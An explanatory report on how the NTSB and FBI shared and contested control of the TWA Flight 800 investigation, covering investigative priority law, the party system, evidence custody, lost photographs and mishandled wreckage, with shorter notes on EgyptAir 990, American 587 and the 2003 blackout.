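# Attack or accident: who leads an investigation before the cause is known, from TWA Flight 800 to the 2003 blackout

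## What do a safety investigation and a criminal investigation each need?

In the United States, two federal agencies can investigate the same plane crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, works out why transport accidents happen and recommends changes to prevent the next one. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) looks for crimes and the people who committed them. When nobody can tell, for days or months, whether someone destroyed the aircraft on purpose, both agencies have a claim to the same wreckage. One has to act as lead agency, which directs the investigation, controls access to the evidence and usually speaks for the investigation. A failed power grid can raise the same question. So can an AI system that does harm, since the cause may be a user's intent, an error, or behaviour that nobody instructed.

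TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, left New York's Kennedy airport at 8:19 p.m. on 17 July 1996. About twelve minutes later it exploded off Long Island, and all 230 people aboard died. The crew had sent no distress call. Most of the aircraft sank to the sea floor, some 120 feet down, so investigators began with little more than floating debris. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000) is the record of a hearing in May 1999. At that hearing, Michael Marx, who had run the NTSB's materials laboratory, agreed that a bomb or a missile was a real possibility early on. Lewis Schiliro, who oversaw the FBI's first response that night, said his agents took that possibility seriously because witnesses had described flare-like objects rising, and because a New York court was then trying Ramzi Yousef for plotting to blow up twelve American airliners.

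Investigators urgently needed to check for both a missile and a fault in the plane, and each required different work on the same wreckage. If someone had fired a missile, that person was still at large under one of the world's busiest flight paths, while a fault that caused the explosion might also be present in other 747s.

### Purpose and proof

*What is the National Transportation Safety Board?*, the NTSB's guide for the public, calls safety recommendations the agency's most important product. The NTSB cannot punish anyone or order a repair. The Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days but does not have to follow them. The FBI investigates with a view to prosecution. Schiliro told the Senate Judiciary Committee that his agents had to decide whether a crime had occurred and, if so, whether a federal prosecution would follow. The laws he cited included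 those on terrorism, destruction of aircraft, crime aboard aircraft and false statements.

The NTSB ends an investigation with a finding of probable cause, its formal statement of why the accident happened. This is unrelated to the "probable cause" that police need for an arrest or a search. Investigators collect the facts, staff analyse them and draft a report, and the five Board members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, decide the cause at a public meeting. The process normally takes about a year, but complex cases can take four years or more. The Board can name the most likely explanation while some questions remain unanswered, but a prosecutor has to prove a particular person's guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

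A report on Flight 800 by fire investigators from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) illustrates the gap. By January 1997 they had concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded. By elimination they identified a fuel probe as the probable source of the spark, but they could not say where the electricity had come from. Their findings were reason enough to inspect the probes in other 747s, but would have left a central part of a criminal case unproven.

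The difference also explains some of the disagreement over when to stop investigating. Marx thought it had become unreasonable to press the bomb and missile theories by the autumn of 1996, when most of the wreckage was in the hangar and showed no bomb or missile damage. The FBI investigated for sixteen months in all and conducted more than 7,000 interviews before it reported no evidence of a crime. Schiliro argued that agents who stopped early and missed a sophisticated attack would have deserved harsh criticism. That is a fair point about criminal work, where ruling out a crime takes longer than finding a likely cause, but it does not settle who should control the wreckage in the meantime.

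### Publicity and witnesses

Safety investigators release information throughout an investigation. The NTSB briefs the press in the first days, sharing only known facts and not speculating about the cause. It usually opens a public docket of factual reports within six months, may hold a public hearing with sworn witnesses, and publishes a final report.

Detectives hold facts back because details that only the culprit could know help them test a confession, and because a suspect who reads what the police have found can destroy evidence or leave the country. At the hangar in Calverton, Long Island, where investigators laid out the 747, the FBI at first banned other people's cameras and insisted on developing all film itself. Frank Zakar, an NTSB metallurgist, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FBI feared leaks. Schiliro gave another reason, that a court would want the original negatives.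 Metallurgists use photographs as everyday working notes, and Marx said that some of his never came back.

Witnesses face different risks in the two inquiries. An NTSB investigation is meant to learn what happened, including from people who made mistakes. It has "no adverse parties" and does not determine anyone's liability, according to the April 2010 printing of regulations in the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, a form for company staff who join an investigation. Anyone the NTSB interviews may bring a lawyer or another representative.

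An FBI interview may be a step towards charging the person interviewed. In the Flight 800 case, after early interviews with mechanics, the FBI also looked into whether anyone had intentionally broken the rules on maintenance, manufacturing or certification. A mechanic who knew that had good reason to say less to the FBI, and also to the NTSB, because the law required the agencies to exchange appropriate information.

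### Custody and destructive tests

A prosecutor needs an unbroken chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence and when, so that a court can trust that the object before it is the one recovered from the sea floor. Henry Hughes, an NTSB investigator with fourteen years of police experience, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that procedures for handling evidence are basically the same at a crime scene and an accident scene. But a lapse does more damage to a criminal case, because a defence lawyer can ask a jury to disregard an unlabelled piece of fuselage that an engineer could often still place by its shape.

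Tests that consume or cut the evidence are a bigger problem because they cannot be repeated. A defendant may want an expert to rerun the test, and a metallurgist may need the fracture surface intact to work out the order in which the structure broke. Under its regulations, the NTSB alone decides how tests in its investigations are done, who does them and who watches.

During the Flight 800 inquiry, an FBI supervisor ordered 1,000 random samples cut from the aircraft. The FBI's chief metallurgist, William Tobin, refused. He thought that the order made no scientific sense, that the wreckage belonged to the NTSB's investigation, and that cutting it up would impede the Board's work.

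A step that preserves one kind of evidence can spoil another. Someone passed on a suggestion, attributed to the Canadian police, to coat the recovered debris with light oil to protect the metal from saltwater corrosion. FBI chemists objected that the oil would contaminate the surfaces they were swabbing for explosives. According to Donald Kerr, who later headed the FBI laboratory, everyone involved reportedly agreed to leave the metal bare. Putting the search for a bomb ahead of preventing corrosion was sensible while a bomb was still a possible cause.

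### The party system

Safety and criminal investigations differ most in how they treat companies that may be at fault. A detective keeps a possible suspect away from the evidence, whereas the NTSB invites the company to take part in the investigation.

Under this arrangement, called the party system, the NTSB's investigator-in-charge asks organisations whose staff, products or services were involved in the accident to supply technical experts. In a plane crash, these organisations typically include the manufacturer and the airline. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has the right to take part without an invitation. The experts work in groups, each led by an NTSB chairman and covering one aspect of the accident. Every member signs the group's field notes and writes any objections on them.

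The NTSB sets strict terms:

- Lawyers, insurers and people who represent claimants may not take part.
- A party must hand over all relevant information.
- It may not give the press investigative information, and it needs permission to pass findings to colleagues outside the investigation.
- It works only on the facts. NTSB staff do their own analysis, although a party may submit proposed findings.

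A company that breaks these rules can lose its place in the investigation. The NTSB defends the system on the grounds that nobody knows a Boeing 747 as well as Boeing does, and that a manufacturer can start fixing a defect sooner if it learns of it early.

The weakness is that the NTSB relies on companies to volunteer documents that may hurt them. In March 1980 Boeing completed a study of heating in the centre wing fuel tank. According to the GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from Congress's auditors, the NTSB did not receive that study until June 1999, almost three years after a centre tank exploded on Flight 800. Boeing (1999) said in a press release that its military division had written the study for the Air Force and that its airliner division had not known of it. The release also quoted Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked for the GAO inquiry, as saying that the investigators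 found no evidence of a conspiracy. An innocent explanation is only partly reassuring, because the NTSB still went without the study for all that time.

The NTSB could not easily do without the parties. Cynthia Lebow, who led a study of the agency by the research organisation RAND, testified that NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, against an industry average of 42 (Salon, 1999). The finished study, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), recommended strengthening the party process and having the Board give a fuller statement of causation.

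Police officers fit awkwardly into these groups. Hughes complained that the FBI would not assign agents to them, whereas five ATF agents worked in his group for about a month and helped a good deal. The FBI's reluctance is at least understandable, because an agent in a group shares notes with the airline and the manufacturer, and either might turn out to be a suspect.

### How each inquiry can damage the other

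Publishing findings can hurt a prosecution even if no suspect reads them. The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to give the defence any important evidence the government holds that favours the accused. A federal report that blames a fuel tank would help someone on trial for bombing the plane. Grassley, who chaired the 1999 hearing, said that this was why the FBI tried to suppress the ATF report. Schiliro gave a milder explanation, saying that James Kallstrom, who led the FBI investigation, thought the report premature, and that the FBI wanted its information to be consistent with a final conclusion in case a defendant emerged.

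The *Brady* problem is a weak reason to keep the report from the NTSB. The duty to disclose evidence to the defense covers what the government holds, whether or not another agency has a copy. Once ATF had written the report, withholding it from safety officials could not remove any duty to disclose it in a future trial.

The opposite danger is that secrecy keeps defective equipment in service. Andrew Vita, a senior ATF official, wrote at the time that possibly 100 similar aircraft in the United States had the same configuration, and that his agency had been ordered not to share the information, putting hundreds of lives at risk. Investigators had signed the report on 20 January 1997, and ATF delivered it to the FBI on 13 March. Whether the FBI then sent it to the NTSB was later disputed.

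The harm was probably small. Vita also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that NTSB staff had helped to develop the theory and already knew it. The NTSB's power to make recommendations before it has found a cause mattered more here than what happened to one document. It had sent the FAA recommendations on 747 centre fuel tanks on 13 December 1996, more than a month before ATF's investigators signed anything.

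Even so, an FBI agent wrote a note two days later calling the recommendations premature. Schiliro described the note as an informal opinion about the recommendations' scientific basis and said that the FBI had never tried to delay them. The note had no effect because the NTSB was still free to publish. The same opinion might have delayed a warning if the FBI had controlled what the NTSB could release.

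### The law in July 1996

Congress had given the NTSB investigative priority, the legal right of one agency's investigation to come before those of others, above all in access to evidence. Section 1131 as it applied on the night of the crash, reconstructed from the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, gave an NTSB aircraft investigation priority over "any investigation" by another federal department or agency. The NTSB had to let other agencies take part as appropriate, but not in deciding the probable cause. The rule bound only federal bodies, so the NTSB had no priority under it over the county police or the county medical examiner.

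The next paragraph, however, let other agencies keep their authority to investigate an accident under their own laws and to get information directly from the companies and witnesses involved. The FBI could therefore lawfully open a criminal case alongside the NTSB's safety investigation, and such parallel investigations were ordinary.

Until Congress added one in November 2000, the statute had no procedure for a handoff, the transfer of investigative priority from one agency to another. It did not specify who would make the decision, what level of suspicion would trigger it, or what the NTSB could go on doing afterwards. Marx understood that the NTSB led "until there is a criminal act that was declared". Schiliro, asked the same thing, agreed that the NTSB had the lead under title 49, but added that each case needed its own judgement. Both men assumed that somebody would make a determination.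 The FBI's *Criminal Aviation Investigations*, a later brochure for victims' families, also leaves out who decides. It states that the NTSB normally investigates airline disasters and that the FBI leads in a criminal one, which works only once someone knows which kind of disaster it is.

The two agencies also had an agreement on accident investigations, dating from 1977. The U.S. Code does not give its terms. The notes there record only that it existed and that Congress ordered the agencies to revise it, in 2000 and again in 2003. The agreement seems to have given the people in the hangar little help. A working agreement should already have settled each agency's role, but Kerr told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people at a review meeting in early 1999 had recognised the need for a memorandum of understanding on the subject, and Zakar asked for one too.

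Until then, the FBI and the NTSB had avoided conflict by habit. Tobin, who had worked alongside the NTSB for 25 years, called Flight 800 an aberration. In earlier cases, he said, the FBI would send a metallurgist to examine the wreckage with the NTSB's people and would bring in more agents only if something looked criminal. This practice depended on the FBI's willingness to start with so few people, because the statute did not require it to.

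### The four cases

After TWA Flight 800 crashed, the FBI took charge in practice, although the law gave the NTSB priority. In 2000 the NTSB attributed the crash to an explosion of fuel vapour in the centre wing tank, most likely caused by a short circuit outside the tank.

EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999 with 217 people aboard. The NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and did not determine why he made them. Egyptian authorities rejected that finding and argued for a mechanical fault.

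American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in Queens, New York, on 12 November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. The crash killed 265 people, five of them on the ground. Many people assumed it was terrorism. The NTSB found that the tail fin had broken off after the first officer's excessive rudder movements.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The grid had no equivalent of the NTSB, so the two governments set up a joint task force. Its Security Working Group looked for malicious action and found no evidence that any had caused the blackout.

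## How did the FBI come to lead the TWA Flight 800 inquiry?

Nobody ever determined that a crime had destroyed TWA Flight 800, so by law the NTSB should have led throughout. The FBI led anyway because it arrived first and with far more people, it supplied much of what the NTSB needed to work, and the NTSB's officials on the scene did little to assert their agency's priority.

### The first night

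The flight to Paris was due to leave at about 7 p.m., but according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, a disabled service vehicle blocked the aircraft at the gate, and staff pulled a bag because they suspected its owner was not on board. They later told the crew that the passenger had been on board all along. At 8:29, ten minutes after take-off, the captain remarked on a "crazy fuel flow indicator" for one of the engines. The cockpit recording stopped at 8:31:12. Thirty-eight seconds later, the captain of another airliner radioed that he had just seen an explosion.

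In *FIREBALL*, Kallstrom (2016), who headed the FBI's New York office, described the evening of the crash. He sent Lewis Schiliro to the Coast Guard station at Moriches, on Long Island, to open a command post. Within about an hour he had spoken to the director of the FBI, the Attorney General and the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall. Hall told him that a ten-man team under the NTSB's vice chairman, Robert Francis, would leave Washington the next day. The FBI therefore had a command post near the crash site before the NTSB's team had set out.

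Kallstrom also learned that the wife of a close friend and fellow agent had been the senior flight attendant. He wrote that his office struggled to stay dispassionate after that.

### Why an attack looked likely

When Kallstrom reached the Coast Guard station at dawn, he was convinced that terrorists had brought the plane down, CNN (2006) reported. He had grounds for suspicion, since terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and a bomb had wrecked a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Yousef, whose trial was still under way, had already tested his method. Schiliro told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Yousef had hidden a small charge on an aircraft and killed a Japanese citizen with it. The bombing at the Atlanta Olympics came ten days after Flight 800 exploded, too late to explain the FBI's first decisions, but it gave agents little reason to relax.

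Safety officials also worried about an attack. John Goglia, a member of the NTSB at the time, recalled in AIN's *TWA 800... 10 years later* (2006) that a ValuJet airliner had crashed in Florida two months earlier and that the NTSB had not yet established whether someone had destroyed it on purpose. The first wreckage from Flight 800 added to the concern, because the part of the fuselage just forward of the wing had been among the first to break away, and it contained the forward cargo hold, where a bomb might have been. Witnesses' reports of rising lights also suggested a possible missile.

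All this justified a large criminal inquiry, but some officials talked as if they already knew the cause. Within days The Independent was reporting that investigators were convinced a bomb had brought down the plane. Senator Orrin Hatch told reporters after a briefing by the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, that it looked like "at least a matter of sabotage". Francis was more careful, calling a criminal act a distinct possibility but not ruling out mechanical failure.

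A week after the crash, Ragavan (1996) reported for NPR in *Fbi* that agents were listing terrorist groups and possible suspects in case investigators found a bomb. They were also checking whether 17 July was an anniversary that mattered to some group. The FBI could make these sensible preparations without controlling the wreckage.

### How the FBI took control

Goglia attributes the FBI's lead mostly to its larger staff. The FBI had more people on Long Island than the NTSB employed in the whole country, he wrote, "so they took control". The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash* (1997) put the FBI's contingent at more than 500 agents. Hughes, who laid out the reconstruction area at Calverton for the NTSB, guessed that the FBI and others in the hangar outnumbered NTSB investigators by about 100 to one.

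The NTSB also depended on the FBI for basic equipment. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Schiliro listed what his agency had provided:

- a trailer for the NTSB to use as a command post at Moriches
- telephone lines there and at the hangar
- round-the-clock guards at the hangar, until February 1998
- four scallop trawlers to rake the seabed after diving stopped in November 1996, with two agents on each

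The two sides even disagreed about who had found the hangar. Hughes said that he and NTSB managers had, while Schiliro credited the FBI's contacts on Long Island. Schiliro's list does show how much the FBI helped, as he intended. But the NTSB was badly placed to insist that it was in charge when it depended on others for guards, telephones and boats.

The FBI also controlled information. Kallstrom and Schiliro told Congress's auditors that the FBI had decided what to pass to the NTSB and when, according to the GAO's *FBI* (1999). They were wary of sharing sensitive material because they thought the party system had a built-in conflict of interest. Hall complained that the FBI had withheld a CIA report concluding that no missile had hit the plane. Weeks before the auditors finished their work, Schiliro had told the Senate that the FBI "had no problem in sharing investigative results with NTSB",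 which is hard to reconcile with what he and Kallstrom told the auditors.

The FBI also did much of the talking. On 23 and 30 August 1996 it announced that laboratory staff had found microscopic traces of explosives. New York managers and Freeh had decided to publish the findings. Each time, the FBI added that it could not conclude that an explosive device had brought the plane down. Kallstrom was less careful in September. He said that the FBI did not have enough evidence to declare a crime, but added, "I know a lot more than I am telling", a remark reported in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Not Telling All of TWA Crash Data*. Listeners could reasonably have assumed that the secret evidence pointed to an attack.

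Other agencies assumed that the FBI was in charge. Raymond Kelly, a Treasury under secretary and longtime friend of Kallstrom, told the GAO that he had ordered ATF to deliver its January 1997 report on the fuel tank only to the FBI because Kallstrom had asked him to and the FBI was the lead investigative agency. Kelly assumed that the FBI would pass on a copy. No one had formally made the FBI the lead agency, but Kelly's treating it as such had much the same practical effect.

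Some of the blame belongs to the NTSB. Hall told the auditors that his agency lost control partly because of Kallstrom's strong personality and the weak personalities of the NTSB officials at the scene. In a written answer to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hughes said that Francis never came to the daily progress meetings and "gave away the Safety Board's authority" without, as far as Hughes knew, consulting staff or headquarters. Hughes added that in more than 110 major investigations he had never known another Board member in charge to be so unavailable.

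Hall's explanation is a little self-serving, since Hughes also wrote that he and others had continually complained to Hall about the handling of evidence and seen little action. The NTSB later accepted fault for letting the FBI take over, according to Aviation Week's *NTSB, Nearing TWA 800 Closure, Admits Fault For Ceding Oversight To FBI*.

The FBI's control had a limit. The NTSB's fuel-tank recommendations of December 1996 seem to have surprised the bureau. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case* reported that an internal FBI memo complained of "blindsiding".

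### Sixteen months to close the criminal case

The FBI could have scaled back much earlier. By the end of August 1996, Tobin, its chief metallurgist, strongly believed that the wreckage showed no sign of a crime. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had urged the FBI to leave only a small group, perhaps one metallurgist and several local agents, who could call for more people if anything suspicious turned up. This would have kept a criminal investigator in the hangar while the NTSB ran the inquiry.

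The FBI kept many agents on the case. In December, The Christian Science Monitor's *30,000 Questions From Under the Sea* reported that Kallstrom had still not determined the cause and that a bomb, a missile and a mechanical failure all remained possible. A year after the crash, the two agencies were making similar public statements. The aviation journalist Ramon Lopez quoted Hall as saying that the wreckage held no evidence of a bomb or missile, and Kallstrom as saying that the FBI had found no credible evidence of a crime. The criminal inquiry still continued for another four months.

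Much of that work did not involve the wreckage. Agents canvassed marinas in three states and traced 371 vessels that had been near Long Island around the time of the crash. They interviewed everyone who had handled the plane at Kennedy and conducted 452 interviews about its previous flight, from Athens. If someone had fired a missile from a boat, these records might have helped identify the boat even if the wreckage showed no sign of a missile. The need to check them is the best argument for the length of the criminal inquiry, but it does not explain why the FBI needed to run the hangar in the meantime.

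On 18 November 1997 Kallstrom announced that the FBI had found no evidence of a criminal act. "We ran out of things to do," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times. Investigators still did not know what had ignited the fuel tank. Kallstrom had written to the victims' families a few days earlier so that the announcement would not surprise them, Rohde reports in *Fbi Ends Probe In Crash Of Flight 800*.

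Lopez (1997) reported that the case then became the NTSB's sole responsibility and that the FBI would reopen its file only if new evidence of a crime appeared. The NTSB had held investigative priority all along, so the FBI was giving up control that nobody had formally transferred to it.

### Did the FBI have the authority?

Senator Grassley opened a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May 1999 by saying that the law required the NTSB to run the investigation and that the FBI had "commandeered" it. The FBI considered its work a model for the future, but Grassley called it "a model of failure, not success".

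Senator Strom Thurmond partly defended the FBI. He was not surprised that it had played such a large part from the start, given the recent bombings and its "vastly superior resources", and he thought it right to search aggressively for a bomb or missile. But he worried that agents might have become preoccupied with a crime, and that this might have delayed both the correct conclusion and the repairs that followed from it.

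Schiliro made a strong practical case for the FBI, arguing that even a 10 percent chance of an attack called for an immediate investigation because the attacker might strike again.

The FBI based its legal case partly on a September 1973 agreement with the NTSB, four years earlier than the one mentioned in the U.S. Code. Under that agreement, if the FBI decided a criminal investigation was necessary, it would conduct one concurrently and in coordination with the NTSB's. The FBI also argued that Congress had given the NTSB priority to reduce duplicate federal accident investigations, and had never put a safety agency ahead of the police when someone had deliberately destroyed an aircraft.

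The second argument is reasonable when investigators know they are dealing with a crime. Here they did not know, and the FBI never concluded that the crash was a crime. As Schiliro had conceded, the NTSB led unless and until someone determined that it was. Tobin went further and said he had been convinced at the time that the NTSB had authority.

The 1973 agreement is better support for the FBI, but only for some of its actions. By the FBI's own description, the agreement also called for a full and quick exchange of information and allowed FBI staff to join the NTSB's groups. The FBI instead limited what it told the NTSB and, according to Hughes, would not assign agents to the groups. It was entitled to run its own criminal investigation, but it had a much weaker claim to control the NTSB's work. Grassley's word "commandeered" seems fair for that control, though the NTSB put up little resistance.

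Goglia remembered the parallel investigations more kindly, writing in AIN that they made the process considerably more complex but worked out "mostly to everyone's satisfaction".

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB announced its finding of probable cause on 23 August 2000, more than four years after the crash. It was certain that an explosion had caused the crash, but less certain about what had ignited the explosion.

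The NTSB concluded without qualification that an explosion of fuel vapour and air in the centre wing tank, not a bomb or missile strike, began the break-up. The tank was nearly empty, and the vapour inside was flammable. Air-conditioning units beneath the tank had been running for about two and a half hours at the gate.

The NTSB thought the spark most likely came from a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage into the fuel gauge wiring. This wiring runs into the tank and normally carries very little power. The FAA's summary of the accident, *Boeing 747-100*, adds that a hidden fault in a gauge component inside the tank probably turned the excess voltage into an electrical arc.

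Goglia described how such a short circuit could happen. In a stored 747 built at about the same time, investigators found worn insulation and bare wires of different voltages touching each other. The gauge wires and the fuel-flow indicator wires ran in the same bundle. The "crazy" fuel-flow reading the captain mentioned may therefore have been a sign of a short circuit, although it does not show where the fault was.

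The NTSB could not determine how the ignition energy was released inside the tank or where the vapour ignited. It considered other possible ignition sources, including lightning, static electricity, a faulty pump, a missile fragment and a small explosive charge placed on the tank. It called all of these "very unlikely", but ruled out a bomb or missile strike as the start of the break-up.

Besides the spark, whose source was uncertain, the NTSB blamed a design philosophy that tried to eliminate every source of ignition while accepting flammable vapour in the tanks. It also criticised the placing of heat sources under the 747's centre tank. Airlines could reduce the danger without knowing where the spark had come from by making the vapour harder to ignite, for instance by filling the empty space in the tanks with nitrogen. The NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* lists that idea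 among the recommendations of December 1996, eleven months before the FBI closed its criminal case.

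## How did divided control affect the TWA Flight 800 wreckage and test results?

The NTSB lost information because it shared the wreckage with the FBI. Photographs disappeared, the FBI would not write a list of the items it had sent for testing, and it probably never forwarded a federal report on the fuel tank. The physical damage to evidence, such as mouldy clothing and hammered metal, had more to do with poor forensic work, which could also have happened with one agency in charge. No witness at the Senate hearing of May 1999 argued that any of this had led the NTSB to the wrong cause.

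The Senate Judiciary Committee published the transcript of that hearing with written answers the witnesses gave afterwards. Hughes, who made most of the complaints, had kept handwritten notes during the investigation. The FBI's two witnesses had less first-hand knowledge. Kerr had joined the bureau in October 1997, when the criminal inquiry was nearly over, and Schiliro had spent about three weeks at the scene. Kallstrom did not testify.

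### Lost film and missing lists

On his second visit to the hangar, in October 1996, Marx had an FBI photographer take the pictures he needed to study how the 747 had broken up. The film went to the FBI's New York office, and Marx never received the pictures. Zakar had also lost film in the first weeks. He handed in one roll, then two or three more that included views of the whole hangar floor, which NTSB managers in Washington wanted to see. An agent put the film next to a piece of paper with Zakar's name on it. For three weeks Zakar checked the cabinet where the prints should have arrived, and found nothing.

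Investigators can photograph a fracture again later, but they cannot photograph where a piece lay once someone has moved it. Trucks were constantly bringing in wreckage, so the early pictures were the hardest to replace.

Schiliro conceded after the hearing that the FBI should have given Zakar his prints. The FBI needed to keep the negatives for a possible trial, but that was never a reason to withhold the prints. A search of the case file had not turned up the negatives either. Schiliro added that the NTSB had no photo laboratory available and would otherwise have used commercial shops, where pictures might have leaked. That is a good reason for the FBI to develop the film, but it left the NTSB with no other copy, which made careful record-keeping more important.

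Marx eventually ignored the signs and brought his own camera. Bernard Loeb, the NTSB's head of aviation safety, had told him in November to do whatever was necessary, and a senior FBI official later gave permission. That permission suggests the NTSB's managers could have settled the matter sooner by insisting.

The NTSB also had trouble finding out where pieces of the aircraft had gone. When Zakar asked for a list of what the FBI had sent to its Washington laboratory, staff refused to supply one but offered to tell him what they knew while he took notes. The parties never got an evidence control log, although Hughes wrote that all of them had pressed for one for months. The log would have recorded which laboratory received each item, who sent it, what the tests found and where the item ended up.

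Schiliro defended the FBI's chain of custody by pointing out that agents on the recovery boats had catalogued what came aboard and that the FBI had logged more than a million items. This did not address Hughes's concern about wreckage leaving the hangar, because a record of its arrival would not show which laboratory had it.

### Clothing, seats and hammered metal

Hughes testified that there were probably dozens of FBI agents at the county medical examiner's office but little effort to establish a chain of custody for the victims' clothing. Clothes from different people ended up together, as did particles taken from the clothes and the bodies. Investigators should photograph wet clothing, air-dry it and wrap it in clean paper, but this clothing went into a refrigerated truck instead. Seven or eight weeks into the investigation, the truck's cooling unit ran out of diesel, and the clothing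 began to grow mould over about a day and a half. Hughes said this destroyed its value as evidence.

If a bomb had exploded in the cabin, the clothing might have held fragments or residue, so the FBI stood to lose at least as much as the NTSB. Kerr said he could not explain what had happened because he had not been there. Schiliro did not dispute the account but said some mistakes were likely in handling over a million pieces of evidence.

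Hughes said that the FBI had decided to remove many of the seat covers, and that they ended up jumbled together in a dumpster. Without knowing which seat a cover came from, investigators could not use a burn or a tear in it to locate an explosion. About two months into the investigation, Hughes searched the dumpster with an FBI agent's help and found whole seats that someone had thrown away by mistake.

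Kerr answered in writing that his staff knew of no seat cushions removed without regard to where blast damage might be. He added that many cushions had come loose in the crash and been found floating, so nobody could have worked out exactly where they belonged. Blast damage would have shown most clearly on the metal frames, which FBI staff had laid out by row and examined. This is a reasonable argument that the loss did little harm, but it addresses only cushions and does not explain how covers and complete seats got into a dumpster.

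The two sides disagreed about how thoroughly the FBI had tested the seats. Hughes said the FBI had swabbed some for explosives and X-rayed some for shrapnel, but had never done either consistently. His team had tagged the seats that still needed examining, and the tags were still there in May 1999. Kerr said in his prepared statement that FBI chemists had tested all the recovered seats, and according to an FBI summary attached to Schiliro's statement, the FBI had X-rayed all the seat cushions. The tags cast doubt on the FBI's account, but they do not prove that nobody tested the seats later. A shared log would have shown whether anyone did. The FBI's own totals are also hard to compare because they may count different things. Kerr counted more than 9,000 swabs and vacuum samples, while the summary lists more than 2,000 swabbings and 3,000 laboratory examinations for residue.

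Hughes also saw an FBI agent from Los Angeles, with some experience of bomb investigations, trying to flatten a piece of wreckage with a hammer. Another agent tugged with pliers at a fragment lodged in a seat back, leaving tool marks on it before anyone had photographed or measured it. Zakar saw agents tear a seat as they pulled fragments out. Such handling destroys information, because the shape of a bent panel can show which way the force came from, and a fresh tool mark can be mistaken for crash damage. Senator Grassley asked the FBI's witnesses about the seat fragments but not about the hammer, and the only reply was Schiliro's general admission of mistakes.

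### Was divided control to blame?

Inexperience explains much of the mishandling. As Hughes understood it, 28 of the roughly 32 FBI evidence teams on the case had little or no training in forensic science. After a few months the FBI asked him to teach new arrivals a four-hour class in the basics. The same people would have handled the clothing if the FBI had been in sole charge, while the outcome under the NTSB would have depended on whether it could find enough trained people.

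Divided control made the mistakes harder to correct. Hughes supervised the reconstruction of the cabin but had to rely on another agency to control who entered the hangar. He complained at several evening meetings that parts were disappearing, but for a long time nobody acted. His group then made a complete count and found that seats had gone missing. After another complaint, he said, the FBI found two or three of its own agents in the hangar without permission at three o'clock on a Saturday morning. The FBI later replied that it knew of no unauthorised access.

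The NTSB's managers deserve some of the blame. Zakar had reported his concerns to his own investigator-in-charge and to the FBI's coordinators, and wrote that neither agency had pursued many of them aggressively.

Mutual suspicion also wasted time. An FBI superior once ordered Tobin to search for an undamaged overhead luggage bin that had supposedly appeared in a salvage ship's video with a charred suitcase inside. The bin was meant to prove that the NTSB was hiding evidence. Tobin asked how a bomb in a suitcase could have brought down a 747 without scratching the bin around it, but was told to go and find the bin.

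Some of the technical disputes did more good. The FBI wanted to rebuild 92 feet of the fuselage to look for patterns of damage in three dimensions, and Schiliro wrote that many senior NTSB managers had objected. According to The American Spectator's *The Ongoing Dissent Over TWA 800* (1999), an article sympathetic to Kallstrom, the argument reached the White House, where the chief of staff, Leon Panetta, sided with the FBI. Panetta sided with the FBI again when Hall wanted to stop searching the seabed. The FBI estimated that investigators recovered 96 percent of the aircraft. A safety agency working alone might have recovered less, since it can recommend repairs without explaining every hole in the wreckage.

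### Outside experts

FBI managers were suspicious of small holes in the fuselage that NTSB specialists recognised as ordinary break-up damage. The FBI wanted an independent opinion from Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre near the hangar. Marx respected Brookhaven's scientists but said they had never examined aircraft wreckage, and the NTSB advised against using them. When the FBI went ahead, Marx's managers insisted that NTSB staff at least oversee the work. Marx did not say that Brookhaven had damaged anything, so the main effect seems to have been delay.

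The FBI had a reasonable case for wanting outside help because, according to Schiliro, the US government had no forensic data on what a missile does to an airliner the size of a 747. The FBI compared the wreckage with fuselages damaged in missile tests in Arizona and California, and found no similarities. The NTSB also wanted experiments, and in 1997 it paid for explosions aboard an old 747 at Bruntingthorpe in England. An FBI metallurgist who attended told Tobin that even the smallest charges had left obvious marks. These tests were more useful than asking Brookhaven to interpret holes of a kind it had never seen.

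The FBI did not always listen to its own experts either. An area on the right side of the aircraft, called the pickle fork, seemed to have a large piece missing. Tobin heard the FBI supervisor at the hangar tell visiting dignitaries about a gap of around 3.5 to 4 inches, roughly the diameter of the most likely missile. Tobin used cardboard cut-outs of the fractured edges to show that only an inch to an inch and a half of metal was missing. The supervisor agreed, but the next day he described the larger gap again. Tobin repeated the demonstration, and two days later the supervisor went back to describing the larger gap. The two men worked for the same agency, so a better division of powers between the FBI and the NTSB would not have helped.

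### The traces of explosives

Within weeks of the crash, chemists had detected traces of high explosive on the wreckage three times. The substances were RDX and PETN, both ingredients of military explosives. Tobin examined the metal where they had found the traces. A bomb breaks metal much faster than exploding fuel vapour does, and a metallurgist can recognise the difference. He found no bomb damage.

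Tobin testified that after the third discovery, Kallstrom excitedly told him they had proof of a bomb. Tobin compared the aircraft to a cardboard box that had explosive residue inside but sides that were "not even bulged out". Kallstrom put his face about six inches from Tobin's and insisted in obscene terms that it was a bomb. Tobin, who believed a public announcement of a bomb was about to come, replied that he would not support one. Someone at the hangar described the argument as a baseball score of three for the bomb technicians and zero for Tobin.

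The FBI's announcements that August did not go as far as blaming a bomb. Kerr attributed this to a careful process in which laboratory staff had warned against jumping to conclusions. Tobin may have prevented a serious error, or his managers may have been more cautious than he feared.

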